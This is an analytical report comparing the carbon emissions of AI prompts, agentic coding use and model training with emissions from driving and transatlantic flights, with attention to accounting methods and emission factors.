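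*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure of 545 grams per kilowatt-hour for 403 very large American sites, 48 per cent above the US average. The paper's own fuel mix, with 38 per cent of the electricity from gas and 15 per cent from coal, does not support this. American gas and coal plants emit roughly 400 and 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the mix should emit about 300. The paper labels its regional values "combustion" intensities, and they may cover only the electricity from plants that burn fuel. Fossil plants supply 54 per cent of the total, and 300 ÷ 0.54 is about 556, close to the reported value. Unless Guidi and colleagues can explain the gap, 545 is not a safe factor to use.

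### Location-based and market-based accounting

Google's electricity figure of 0.023 grams uses market-based accounting, and the 0.083-gram figure uses location-based accounting. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes both methods. The organisation, which writes some of the most widely used rules for corporate emissions reports, requires companies that buy power under contract to publish both totals.

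Under location-based accounting, a company multiplies its electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the grids where it operates. Under market-based accounting, it uses the carbon intensity of the power it has contracted to buy. If it pays a wind farm for its output and receives a certificate for every megawatt-hour, it can count the same amount of its own consumption as carbon-free, even if a gas plant was supplying its data centre at the time.

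The gap between location-based and market-based emissions is large and, at Google, growing. EY's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, lists 15.1 million tonnes of location-based emissions for 2025 and 2.8 million tonnes market-based. Alphabet used 44 TWh of energy that year, nearly all of it electricity, so the intensities were roughly 344 and 64 grams per kilowatt-hour. At these intensities, the location-based emissions from the electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt stay at 0.083 grams, while the market-based emissions fall from 0.023 to 0.015 grams. Google could truthfully announce a cut of one third even though neither the prompt's energy use nor the average intensity of the grids had changed.

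Purchases of clean electricity also contributed to the improvement Google announced in 2025. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt's electricity emissions fell by a factor of 47 in a year, because energy use fell 33-fold and market-based intensity fell 1.4-fold. Google's location-based intensity fell only from 366 to 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, so by that method emissions would still have fallen about 35-fold.

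Supporters of market-based accounting argue that it gives companies a reason to buy clean power. If a contract didn't lower a company's reported emissions, fewer companies would sign one, and developers would find it harder to finance new wind and solar farms. Google signed agreements for a record 12 gigawatts of clean energy in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

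Critics reply that the purchases may have little to do with the electricity a data centre actually uses. Companies can match purchases to consumption over a whole year, so they can count solar power bought at noon against gas power used at midnight. The certificates may also come from an old plant that would have run anyway. Ressel of the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that Google uses energy bought elsewhere to "obscure real emissions". He also said that Google reports only market-based emissions. Alphabet publishes a location-based total for the whole company as well, but his claim is true of the prompt study, whose headline result is market-based.

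Alphabet's accounts show another weakness of annual matching. The company says it procured 100 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025, measured annually and worldwide. Its market-based emissions were still 2.8 million tonnes, two thirds of them in Asia Pacific. Market-based emissions were 84 per cent of the location-based total in that region, compared with 7 per cent in North America. This is probably because the rules do not let a company use certificates from one region's market to cover consumption in another's. A prompt answered in Asia could therefore have market-based emissions several times Google's global average.

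Two consumers may also count the same clean electricity. To prevent this, when one company claims a wind farm's output, everyone else on the grid should use a residual mix, which is the average of the power that nobody has claimed. EY includes Alphabet's warning that comprehensive residual mixes exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, double counting may still occur.

Location-based accounting avoids most of these problems. Companies on the same grid use similar factors, and none can lower its total by buying certificates. But a company that finances a new wind farm gets almost no credit for it. Annual averages also hide differences between hours, although companies could use hourly factors where they exist.

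Location-based emissions are the better main figure for comparisons with driving. The standard figure for a car counts exhaust emissions and deducts nothing for solar panels or carbon credits the driver has bought. Comparing it with a market-based figure for AI would give only AI credit for purchases. The market-based figure can still appear as a labeled second result.

GHG Protocol's 2015 rules may change. A working group proposed that large companies match their clean power to their consumption hour by hour, and buy it only from plants that could plausibly deliver it to them. The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies. Many opponents feared that the cost would drive buyers out of the market. Supporters argued that without such a rule, corporate demand would not lead to new clean plants. In July 2026 the organisation's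 standards board asked for more work on several market-based approaches, so companies still use the 2015 rules.

### Average and marginal intensity

Both accounting methods divide up emissions that have already occurred, and neither measures the emissions caused by one more request. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* states that inventory totals do not directly represent changes in the atmosphere. Estimating a change requires the marginal intensity, which is the extra emissions from one more kilowatt-hour of demand.

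Suppose a grid gets 60 per cent of its electricity from nuclear and hydropower and 40 per cent from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its average intensity is 0.4 × 450 = 180 grams. If the nuclear and hydro plants already produce all they can, extra demand makes the gas plants burn more fuel, and the marginal intensity is 450 grams. A prompt that uses 0.24 Wh causes emissions of 0.043 grams if calculated with the average intensity and 0.108 grams with the marginal intensity. On a grid that runs mostly on coal but adjusts its gas plants to follow demand, the marginal intensity would be lower than the average. The marginal intensity can be close to zero in a windy hour when operators are switching off wind turbines for lack of demand.

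Over several years, extra demand also affects which plants companies build or close. Vanderbauwhede argues in *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* that expected growth in AI is leading power companies to keep old fossil plants open and develop new ones. This is a claim about marginal emissions, but his model uses the global average intensity. If he is right about the power companies, the model may understate the emissions from running AI. It may overstate them if AI companies are financing clean plants that nobody else would have built. Both possibilities depend on which plants would exist without the AI industry's demand, which is also the central question in the dispute over market-based accounting.

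Guidi and colleagues use average carbon intensity to estimate the footprint of existing data centres, but they recommend marginal methods for deciding where and when to run a new one. For individual requests, too, an average intensity is suitable for describing AI's footprint, while a marginal intensity is better for estimating the emissions someone would avoid by not sending a prompt. The distinction hardly matters for a petrol car, because a mile not driven saves roughly the fuel of an average mile. Because nobody can observe which power plant responded to a particular prompt, marginal intensities come from models, and most published comparisons use averages.

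### Gas plants behind the meter

A grid average of either kind can be wrong for a data centre that has its own power plant. In behind-the-meter generation, a plant supplies a site directly, without passing its power through the public grid. Developers choose this mainly for speed. New transmission lines can take four to eight years in advanced economies, Xie and colleagues note, while crews can install gas turbines within weeks. For sites with such plants, they blend the two supplies:

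intensity = grid share × grid intensity + on-site share × on-site intensity

In Tennessee, on-site gas raises the carbon intensity of the electricity used by AI data centres from the grid average of 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512. This increases the prompt's emissions by more than half, from 0.079 to 0.123 grams. Almost all the on-site power in the study's 2024 data came from simple-cycle turbines, which are less efficient than large modern gas plants because they waste the heat in their exhaust. If these turbines emit around 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, they must supply (512 − 330) ÷ (600 − 330), or about two thirds, of the electricity. These figures exclude emissions from producing and transporting the gas, including methane leaks.

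Xie and colleagues project that on-site gas plants will cancel most of the benefit of a cleaner grid in Texas. Their totals imply that the state's AI data centres emitted about 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. If those sites took all their power from the grid, the figure would fall to about 197 grams by 2030, and the prompt would emit 0.047 grams. With the on-site plants that developers have announced, the figure would fall only to about 315 grams, and the prompt would emit 0.076 grams.

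The projection depends on developers carrying out their plans. Xie and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply 20 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030, and assume these sites will not later switch to the grid. The IEA used satellite images to track on-site gas projects in the United States and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. A reliable on-site supply also needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the site demands, and turbines are scarce. Even so, the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030.

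Estimates can also accidentally omit on-site power plants. If a company owns both the data centre and its turbines, the turbines' emissions count as direct emissions, separately from those of purchased electricity. An estimate based only on purchased electricity would miss them.

### Spreading hardware and training over requests

A request's full footprint also includes its shares of the emissions from hardware and training.

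Google's 0.010 grams, mostly for hardware, is 30 per cent of the prompt's market-based total of 0.033 grams but only 11 per cent of its location-based total of 0.093 grams. A percentage for embodied emissions therefore means little unless the source also states how it counted emissions from electricity.

According to a non-systematic review by Kim and colleagues, many studies argue that operational emissions make up the dominant share of AI's footprint. De Vries-Gao cites an embodied share of 23 per cent for information and communication technology as a whole, and a lower share for data centres because they use so much electricity. In the worst case of a model that Vanderbauwhede presented in September 2026, however, embodied emissions are of the same order as operational ones.

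Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how long servers last. Vanderbauwhede assumes three years, which he calls conservative because he says operators replace GPU servers after one and a half to two years. Halving the lifetime of Google's hardware would double the hardware's contribution to about 0.020 grams per prompt. That would be nearly half of the market-based total, or about a fifth of the location-based total.

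The embodied share looks even larger in company accounts. EY lists 9.0 million tonnes for Alphabet's capital goods, such as servers and buildings, in 2025. The figure also includes a small amount from the use of products Alphabet sold. It is three times the company's market-based electricity emissions, but 0.6 times its location-based ones. Companies record these emissions in the year they buy the equipment rather than spreading them over its life, so a construction boom raises the total immediately. Axios reports that Google's total emissions rose by 18 per cent in 2025, largely because of AI hardware manufacturing, while its electricity-related emissions fell by 3 per cent.

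Each request's share of the training emissions depends on a forecast of the model's total use. The table divides the estimated 3,088 tonnes for training GPT-4 by three possible totals. Its last column assumes a billion requests a day.

| Requests over the model's life | Training emissions per request (g) | Time to reach the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.31 | 10 days |
| 100 billion | 0.031 | 100 days |
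| 1 trillion | 0.0031 | 2.7 years |

For comparison, the electricity for the Gemini prompt emits 0.083 grams under location-based accounting. Training could therefore account for almost none or most of a request's footprint, depending on how popular the model is and how soon the company replaces it.

The training total is uncertain too. It may cover only the final training run, or also failed runs, trial runs and data preparation. Some companies use a large model to help train a smaller one, so analysts must decide how much of the large model's training to assign to the smaller one's requests.

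Training emissions belong in an estimate of AI's average footprint, but once a model has been trained, one more request adds nothing to them. Skipping prompts could reduce training emissions only if enough people did it to make companies train fewer or smaller models in future.

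## Estimating the emissions of a car mile and of a flight

The average American petrol car emits 400 grams of CO2 per mile from its exhaust. Including fuel production and the car's manufacture could raise that to more than 500 grams. Estimates for a flight vary even more. For one passenger flying one way from New York to Paris, Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* reports results from five online calculators ranging from 322 to 1,000 kilograms.

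### A mile in a petrol car

The exhaust figure depends on the carbon in the fuel and the car's fuel economy. When petrol burns, each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air. That is why a US gallon weighing about six pounds produces about 20 pounds of CO2, or 8,887 grams. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle* uses the fuel economy of the average petrol vehicle, which gives:

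8,887 g per gallon ÷ 22.2 miles per gallon = 400 g per mile

The same division works for any petrol car. One that does 35 miles per gallon emits 254 grams per mile, and a pickup that does 15 emits 592. For diesel, the figure to divide is 10,180 grams per gallon. British gallons are a fifth larger than American ones, so dividing a British fuel economy rating by 1.2 converts it to the American miles per gallon used here.

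EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* uses a slightly lower average of 393 grams of CO2e per mile. It assumes 22.8 miles per gallon, the 2022 average for cars and light trucks, and adds 0.6 per cent for methane and nitrous oxide. The two EPA figures differ by less than 2 per cent, so either will do for a comparison with AI.

### What changes when more is counted

EPA notes that extracting, refining and transporting the fuel causes further emissions, but does not say how much. Jet fuel gives a rough idea, because it also comes from crude oil. *How much CO2 does your flight emit?* (2024), from the airlines' trade association IATA, compares the factors that flight calculators use. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel emits 3.16 kilograms of CO2, while Google's calculator uses 3.84, about 21 per cent more, because it includes fuel production. If production adds a similar share for petrol,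 an average mile comes to about 485 grams. This figure is fairer if the carbon intensity used for AI covers the life cycle of the power supply.

A car's manufacturing emissions can be spread over its life, as a server's can. If making a car emits 8 tonnes, manufacture adds 53 grams to each mile if its owners drive it 150,000 miles, or 107 grams if they scrap it after 75,000. The emissions and mileages here are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a careful comparison would use figures for a particular model.

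The average petrol car's exhaust emissions are 249 grams per kilometre with only the driver in it, or 62 grams per person with four people.

For an electric car, EPA assumes 3.60 miles per kilowatt-hour and the US average grid intensity of 373 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which gives 104 grams per mile. This omits power line losses, which EPA includes when it calculates emissions from household electricity. Adding them gives 109 grams. Emissions vary widely by grid. Before line losses, they would be about 12 grams per mile at France's average intensity and 193 at India's. Using EPA's national marginal intensity for the US, 672 grams per kilowatt-hour, instead of the average gives 187 grams per mile.

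| One mile of driving | Emissions (g) |
|---|---|
| Petrol car, exhaust only | 400 |
| Petrol car, with fuel production | 485 |
| Petrol car, with fuel production and manufacture | 540 |
| The same petrol car, per person with two people in it | 270 |
| Electric car, average US grid, with line losses | 109 |
| The same electric car, with manufacture | 190 |

The last row is based on an assumed 12 tonnes of emissions from making the electric car, which is more than for the petrol car because of the electric car's battery. Both electric rows leave out the emissions from producing the coal and gas that power stations burn.

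Comparing AI use with driving is simpler if the car is electric and charges on the same grid that supplies the data centre. The comparison then doesn't require the grid's carbon intensity, because a kilowatt-hour moves the car 3.6 miles however the electricity is generated.

### Why a car-year is not a fixed unit

A car-year is a car's emissions in grams per mile multiplied by the miles it travels in a year, so it depends on both fuel economy and driving habits. EPA estimated it at 5.1 tonnes in an early fact sheet and at 4.7 tonnes in EPA (2016). The agency now gives 4.6 tonnes on its page about typical vehicles and 4.29 tonnes in its calculator. The table uses each value to convert 6 million tonnes into a number of cars.

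| Source of the car-year | Miles per gallon | Miles per year | Tonnes per car | Cars equal to 6 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, early fact sheet | 21.0 | 12,000 | 5.1 | 1.2 million |
| EPA, 2016 | 21.6 | 11,400 | 4.7 | 1.3 million |
| EPA, typical vehicle page | 22.2 | 11,500 | 4.6 | 1.3 million |
| EPA, calculator | 22.8 | 10,917 | 4.29 | 1.4 million |
| EPA, calculator, electric car | – | 10,917 | 1.13 | 5.3 million |

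Published AI comparisons use different figures for a car's annual emissions, often without stating them. In *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, Joshi (2026) equates about 6 million tonnes a year from generators that Anthropic ordered with the annual emissions of 1.8 million fossil-fuelled cars, which implies 3.3 tonnes per car. He took the conversion from a tool by Project Drawdown, a climate organisation. At EPA's 393 grams per mile, a car would emit 3.3 tonnes in about 8,500 miles, so the tool may assume less driving, more efficient cars or both. At EPA's 4.6 tonnes per car a year, the same emissions would equal those of 1.3 million cars.

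*Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction* (Werner, 2026) equates 101.5 million tonnes of emissions with 24 million cars, which implies 4.2 tonnes per car per year. The per-car figure probably comes from EPA's calculator, since dividing 101.5 million by the calculator's 4.29 tonnes gives 23.7 million cars. The same emissions would equal 22 million cars at 4.6 tonnes each, or about 30 million at 3.3 tonnes.

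The lower a source's estimate of a car's annual emissions, the more cars a given total equals. "Cars on the road" figures from different sources are therefore comparable only after converting them back to tonnes. EPA's estimate also counts only exhaust emissions, so an AI total that includes building the data centres will equal more cars than it would if both figures covered the same kinds of emissions.

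### ICAO's method for a flight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, runs a widely used flight calculator. ICAO (2010) sets out the method in full. It estimates the fuel for the whole aircraft, removes the part due to freight and divides the rest among the passengers:

CO2 per passenger = 3.157 × (fuel × passengers' share of the load) ÷ (economy seats × share of seats filled)

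Burning a kilogram of jet fuel emits 3.157 kilograms of CO2, a factor that later sources round to 3.16. An Airbus A330 flight between New York and Paris illustrates the steps.

**Distance.** The great-circle distance, the shortest over the Earth's surface, is about 5,830 kilometres. Aircraft fly further because of weather, traffic and waiting to land, so ICAO adds 125 kilometres to any route over 5,500 kilometres. The total is 5,955 kilometres, or 3,215 nautical miles.

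ICAO's fuel table gives 38.0 tonnes of fuel for an A330 flying 3,000 nautical miles and 44.3 tonnes for 3,500. Interpolating gives 40.7 tonnes. ICAO's actual calculator averages the fuel use of every aircraft type scheduled on the route, weighted by the number of departures.

Many passenger aircraft also carry cargo in the hold, so ICAO divides the fuel between passengers and cargo by weight. It counts 100 kilograms for each passenger with luggage, plus 50 kilograms for each seat to cover the seats, galleys, toilets and crew. On wide-body aircraft over the North Atlantic, the passengers' share of the fuel was 82.19 per cent.

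**Seats and load factor.** ICAO works out how many economy seats would fit if the whole cabin were economy class. It then multiplies this by the load factor, the share of seats that passengers fill, which was 78.77 per cent on these routes. If the A330 has room for 350 economy seats, the emissions are shared among 276 passengers:

3.157 × (40,744 kg × 0.8219) ÷ (350 × 0.7877) = 383 kg of CO2

**Cabin class.** Premium seats take up more floor space, so fewer people fit in the aircraft. On flights over 3,000 kilometres, the 2010 method counts a premium passenger as two economy passengers, so a business-class traveller on this flight would account for 767 kilograms.

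The result is sensitive to the assumed seat count of 350. With 300 seats, an economy passenger's share rises to 447 kilograms. With 350 seats, the share is 503 kilograms if 60 per cent are filled and 336 kilograms if 90 per cent are filled.

The freight rule has a smaller but still visible effect. Under ICAO's weights, the A330 in the example would be carrying just under 10 tonnes of cargo. *Harmonized GHG Emission Factors for Air Travel in Germany* (Allekotte, Kräck and Kämper, 2026) recommends counting only the 100 kilograms for each passenger and nothing for the seats. That change would reduce passengers' share of the load to about 74 per cent and each passenger's emissions to about 345 kilograms.

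ICAO has since expanded the calculator from two cabin classes to four: economy, premium economy, business and first (ICAO, 2025). It says the old model may have assumed too many economy seats and so underestimated emissions per seat. The calculator now uses the cabin layout of the airline's actual aircraft (ICAO, 2026). The method summary in ICAO's training slides multiplies by the "passenger load factor", where the 2010 formula divides by it. A fuller aircraft should have lower emissions per passenger, so multiplying makes sense only if the slides use the term to mean the passengers' share of the load.

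### Fuel production and aircraft manufacture

ICAO counts only the CO2 that the engines emit in flight. Adding emissions from fuel production, using Google's factor, raises the A330 passenger's total from 383 to 466 kilograms.

Aircraft manufacture adds very little to a flight's emissions, because a long-haul aircraft burns so much fuel over its life. Suppose building one emits 10,000 tonnes and it makes 12,000 flights like the one to Paris. Its engines will emit about 1.5 million tonnes of CO2, so manufacture adds about 0.6 per cent. Even if building the aircraft emitted several times as much, the addition would be small compared with the uncertainty about seats.

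Manufacture accounts for a larger share of emissions for AI than for flying, so leaving it out on both sides of a comparison favours AI. Google's estimate of embodied emissions was 11 per cent of a prompt's location-based total. Science Feedback found a mismatch that favours flying in a widely shared claim that ten ChatGPT conversations a day for a year emit as much as a flight from New York to Paris. The AI figure came from a life-cycle tool, while ICAO's flight figure covered only burnt fuel.

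### Non-CO2 effects

Aircraft also warm the climate in ways that CO2 estimates don't include. In cold, humid air, water vapour from the engines freezes onto soot and other particles and forms contrails, which can spread into thin clouds that trap heat. Nitrogen oxides from the engines help form ozone, a greenhouse gas, although they also shorten the life of methane in the atmosphere.

Scientists measure these effects as effective radiative forcing, the change they make to the Earth's energy balance. The most widely used estimate, published in 2021 by David Lee of Manchester Metropolitan University and colleagues, put aviation's total forcing in 2018 at about 101 milliwatts per square metre. CO2 accounted for 34 milliwatts and non-CO2 effects for 67, or two thirds. The 90 per cent range for the non-CO2 part was 21 to 111 milliwatts. If the CO2 figure is correct, aviation's total warming effect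 could therefore be 1.6 to 4.2 times that of its CO2 alone.

Later research has not removed the uncertainty. *New ANCEN report maps key knowledge gaps in aviation’s non‑CO₂ climate effects*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), introduces a review by a European network of experts. They found that non-CO2 effects make up a large fraction of aviation's forcing but are much less certain than the effect of CO2. They attribute the uncertainty to sparse observations, incomplete knowledge of the surrounding atmosphere and weaknesses in climate models. Lee led the review with Ulrike Burkhardt of the German Aerospace Center, according to GreenAir News.

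#### Choosing a multiplier

The multiplier that converts a new flight's CO2 into its total warming effect depends on the period over which the warming is added up. Lee and colleagues' estimates correspond to a multiplier of about 4 over 20 years and 1.7 over 100 years. The standard CO2e values for methane and nitrous oxide also use 100 years, so 1.7 is the more consistent choice when the AI figure is in CO2e. Lee and colleagues' central values also imply that aviation's total forcing is about three times that of its CO2, but this ratio is not the right multiplier for a new flight because it compares the contrails of a single year, most of which last only hours, with CO2 that has built up over decades of flying.

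Allekotte and colleagues report that the British government recommends the same multiplier of 1.7. ICAO applies none, explaining on its website that scientists have not agreed on a multiplier and that it will adopt one if they do. IATA also objects, saying that such methods "lack scientific validity yet", although the airlines it represents have an interest in lower figures.

Leaving the effect out because it is uncertain amounts to using a multiplier of 1, which is below Lee's entire range for aviation's total forcing. It is better to report the CO2 alone and then the total with a multiplier of 1.7, stating that the second number is less certain.

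A single multiplier describes an average flight, but individual flights can differ greatly. A flight through dry air may leave no lasting contrail, while another that burns the same amount of fuel may leave one that warms the climate for hours. Allekotte and colleagues describe a German method that estimates these effects from each flight's characteristics, instead of applying the multiplier of 3 that many calculators have used. Since 2025, the EU has required airlines in its emissions trading system to report non-CO2 effects for each flight.

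### Why calculators give 322 to 1,000 kilograms

ICAO's calculator gave the lowest of Science Feedback's five results, 322 kilograms of CO2 per passenger. Burning a kilogram of jet fuel emits about 3.16 kilograms of CO2, so this result corresponds to 102 kilograms of fuel per passenger. The table applies different emission factors to that amount of fuel.

| What the factor counts | kg per kg of fuel | New York to Paris, one way (kg) |
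|---|---|---|
| Burning the fuel (ICAO and IATA) | 3.16 | 322 |
| Burning and producing the fuel (Google) | 3.84 | 391 |
| Burning the fuel, with non-CO2 effects (UK government) | 5.40 | 550 |
| Burning and producing the fuel, with non-CO2 effects at 1.7 | 6.05 | 616 |
| Burning the fuel, with the older multiplier of 3 | 9.48 | 966 |

The choice of factor alone can therefore explain nearly the whole range, even if the calculators all assume the same fuel burn. Science Feedback does not name the other four calculators, so readers cannot tell which choice produced which result.

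Calculators also differ on fuel per passenger. Stay Grounded (2025), a campaign group, lists a result for London to New York from atmosfair, a German organisation that sells carbon offsets, of 1,233 kilograms of CO2, or 2,346 kilograms of CO2e with non-CO2 effects. These figures are for a return trip, since the distance given is 11,200 kilometres. This is 110 grams of CO2 per kilometre, twice the 55 grams implied by ICAO's result for New York and Paris. The two routes are similar in length, so most of the gap must come from different aircraft, seating, load factors or freight rules. At atmosfair's rate, a one-way flight between New York and Paris would emit about 640 kilograms of CO2, or 1,220 kilograms of CO2e.

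Differences in how methods treat distance and ground operations have a smaller effect on the estimates. According to the UK government's *A comparison of aviation emissions methodologies*, some methods use the great-circle distance, while others use flight plans or actual flight tracks. Methods also have to estimate the fuel that aircraft burn while taxiing and taking off. The calculator from the Swiss offset provider myclimate also includes indirect emissions from operating the aircraft.

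Allekotte and colleagues give emission factors that account for fuel production, non-CO2 effects and cabin class. For long flights they recommend 186 grams of CO2e per passenger-kilometre in economy, 372 in business and 538 in first class. Over the 5,830 kilometres between Paris and New York, that comes to about 1,080, 2,170 and 3,140 kilograms. These factors are for flights to and from Germany, so they fit a Paris flight only approximately. The 148 grams that Rottenberg and colleagues used for the flight from Beijing would give 863 kilograms for the same trip.

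Which result to use depends on what the comparison covers. ICAO's calculator is suitable if it covers only burnt fuel, but the 322-kilogram figure may predate the calculator's change to four cabin classes and should be recalculated. If the comparison covers the full warming effect, around 1,000 kilograms for an economy seat is better supported, and using 322 kilograms would overstate AI's emissions relative to the flight by a factor of about three.

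Emissions per kilometre also depend on the length of the flight. Allekotte and colleagues give 284 grams per passenger-kilometre for economy flights under 500 kilometres and 141 for those between 1,500 and 4,000, mainly because takeoff uses so much fuel. Their long-haul economy figure is 186 grams, which is less than the 249 grams per kilometre that an average American car emits with only the driver in it. A transatlantic flight of 5,800 kilometres has a large footprint because it covers much more distance than most people drive in a day.

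### One passenger or the whole aircraft

"A transatlantic flight" can mean one passenger's share or everything the aircraft emits. In the A330 example, the whole aircraft burns 40.7 tonnes of fuel and emits

40.7 tonnes × 3.157 ≈ 129 tonnes of CO2

while one economy passenger's share is 383 kilograms. The aircraft's emissions equal about 28 car-years at EPA's 4.6 tonnes, and the passenger's share equals one month of driving. Anyone who mistook one meaning for the other would be wrong by a factor of about 335. The total for the aircraft also includes the freight, so multiplying one passenger's share by the number of passengers will not reproduce it.

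The version of ICAO's calculator for UN agencies (ICAO, 2026) avoids the confusion by using separate sheets for emissions from a whole aircraft and from a single passenger. Published comparisons should be as clear. Using Rottenberg and colleagues' factor, the estimated 3,088 tonnes from training GPT-4 equal the emissions of about 1,900 passengers flying from Beijing to New York. ICAO's 2010 fuel table implies that a Boeing 777 emits about 287 tonnes of CO2 on that route, so the training run also equals about 11 whole-aircraft flights. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a headline that gave only "1,900 flights" or "11 flights" would give readers very different impressions.

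A passenger's share of a flight's emissions is also an average. If one person cancels, the aircraft still flies and burns only slightly less fuel, because it is about 100 kilograms lighter. Emissions fall by the full share only if enough people stop flying for the airline to cut a flight or use a smaller aircraft.

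## Dividing one by the other: requests, miles and flights

One text prompt emits about as much CO2 as driving 38 centimetres, and a year of intensive work with AI agents emits about as much as driving 1,100 miles. Both results assume that data-centre electricity emits 396 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and that an average American petrol car emits 400 grams per mile. The flight comparisons start from 322 kilograms for one passenger flying one way from New York to Paris.

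These three inputs count only the CO2 from burning fuel in a power station, a car or an aircraft. The electricity factor lies between 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the figure for the grids that supply Google, and the 439 grams per kilowatt-hour consumed that IEA data imply. The flight figure is the least reliable because it is the lowest of five calculators' results.

### Text prompts

Elsworth and colleagues measured the median Gemini prompt at 0.24 Wh, which gives:

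0.24 Wh × 396 g per kWh = 0.095 g

400 g ÷ 0.095 g ≈ 4,200 prompts per mile

322,000 g ÷ 0.095 g ≈ 3.4 million prompts per flight

A person who sent 100 such prompts every day would match one mile of driving after six weeks and the flight after 93 years.

At Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt, driving a mile emits as much as about 13,000 prompts, and the flight as much as about 10.7 million. That figure is market-based and includes hardware, so Google's location-based figure for electricity alone, 0.083 grams, is more comparable with the car and flight figures. It gives about 4,800 prompts for the mile and 3.9 million for the flight.

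Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, it takes 1,700 messages to match the carbon footprint of driving a mile and 1.4 million to match that of the flight. Someone who often uploads long documents would need far fewer requests.

An electric car that charges on the data centre's grid uses about 278 Wh per mile, so a mile equals about 1,200 median prompts.

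Multiplying the emissions from one request by thousands assumes that emissions rise in proportion to use. The computer scientist Anne-Laure Ligozat told Science Feedback that this can hide threshold effects. A small server may be enough for a few requests a day, while thousands need a larger one. Building the larger server produces more emissions, but it may handle each request more efficiently. Her objection matters most for an organisation that runs a model on its own server. It applies less to Google's figure, which comes from a large fleet in normal service and includes idle machines.

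### A year of agentic use

Hausfather's eight weeks of Claude Code use, described in The Climate Brink, averaged an estimated 3.0 kWh a day. Over a year, that gives:

3.0 kWh × 365 = 1,095 kWh

1,095 kWh × 0.396 kg per kWh = 434 kg

434 kg ÷ 0.400 kg per mile ≈ 1,100 miles

434 kg ÷ 322 kg per flight ≈ 1.3 flights

Hausfather's own total is lower, at about 370 kilograms, because he used the US average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour. He chose an average because Anthropic does not disclose where its data centres are or how they get their power.

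Other heavy users have made similar estimates. *AI and Energy*, a personal blog post, estimates that its writer used 100 kWh in a month on nearly two billion tokens, mostly through daily work with Claude Code. The blogger had earlier estimated about one kilowatt-hour a week for ordinary prompts. In driving terms, that is an increase from about 50 miles a year to about 1,200.

On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Arthur Clune's estimate that a developer who spends $100 a day on tokens could end the year with emissions equal to a short-haul flight or 600 miles by car. With the inputs used here, driving 600 miles emits as much as using about 1.7 kWh of electricity a day for a year, a little more than Couch's median working day of 1.3 kWh.

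Hunner (2026) takes Couch's 1.3 kWh as a daily figure and calculates that it is 3.7 per cent of average US electricity generation per person. To convert it into emissions, he starts with 370 grams per kilowatt-hour and adds 48 per cent, assuming that data centres use more carbon-intensive electricity. At the resulting 548 grams per kilowatt-hour, a day's use is equivalent to driving 1.8 miles. The 48 per cent is the doubtful uplift from Guidi and colleagues' study, and at 396 grams per kilowatt-hour the equivalent is 1.3 miles.

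The table converts several levels of use, based on the starting inputs. The 1.3 kWh row assumes 240 working days a year, while the other rows cover every day.

| Use over a year | Electricity (kWh) | Emissions (kg) | Miles by petrol car | One-way flights, New York to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 median text prompts a day | 8.8 | 3.5 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Agents, 1.3 kWh per working day | 312 | 124 | 310 | 0.4 |
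| Agents, 1.2 kWh a day (Hausfather's low estimate) | 438 | 173 | 430 | 0.5 |
| Agents, 3.0 kWh a day (his central estimate) | 1,095 | 434 | 1,100 | 1.3 |
| Agents, 5.9 kWh a day (his high estimate) | 2,154 | 853 | 2,100 | 2.6 |

Hausfather puts the average American's footprint at about 18 tonnes a year. A hundred text prompts a day would add 0.02 per cent to that. His own AI use, at 434 kilograms a year, would add 2.4 per cent, which is less than a tenth of the emissions from an average petrol car. Because use varies this much, readers can learn very little about their own footprint from a comparison that does not specify the kind of use.

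Much of the heavy use is also for work. Hausfather's total combines personal and professional use, and Couch's agents mostly write software for his job. A company would normally include such emissions in its own accounts, as it would an employee's business flights. Comparing them with a holiday flight shows their size but can suggest that the employee alone is responsible for them.

### Matching the boundaries

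Both sides of the division should cover the same stages and climate effects and use the same kind of accounting. This requires emission factors for fuel production. The British energy department (DESNZ) supplies these for several fuels in its guide to emission factors, *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting* (2026).

Producing petrol adds 18.3 kilograms of CO2e per gigajoule of fuel. A US gallon contains about 0.12 gigajoules, so production adds about 2.2 kilograms, or 25 per cent, to the 8.9 kilograms from the exhaust. The total for an average mile is therefore about 500 grams. This is a better estimate than 485 grams, which is based on the percentage for jet fuel.

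Supplying fuel to power stations also causes emissions. DESNZ puts these at 9.3 kilograms per gigajoule for natural gas and 16.5 for coal. Burning the fuels emits about 56 and 95 kilograms per gigajoule respectively, so the supply chain adds about 17 per cent in both cases. This raises the data-centre figure from 396 grams per kilowatt-hour to about 463. DESNZ's factors describe British and European fuel supplies, and gas from fields that leak more methane would add more.

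| What the AI figure counts | Matching figure for a petrol car | Matching figure for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Power station emissions (396 g per kWh) | Exhaust (400 g per mile) | Burnt fuel (322 kg) |
| Also producing the power stations' fuel (463 g per kWh) | Also producing the petrol (500 g per mile) | Also producing the jet fuel (391 kg) |
| Also making chips, servers and buildings | Also making the car (about 550 g per mile) | Also making the aircraft (about 393 kg) |
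| Also training and developing the model | No standard figure | No standard figure |
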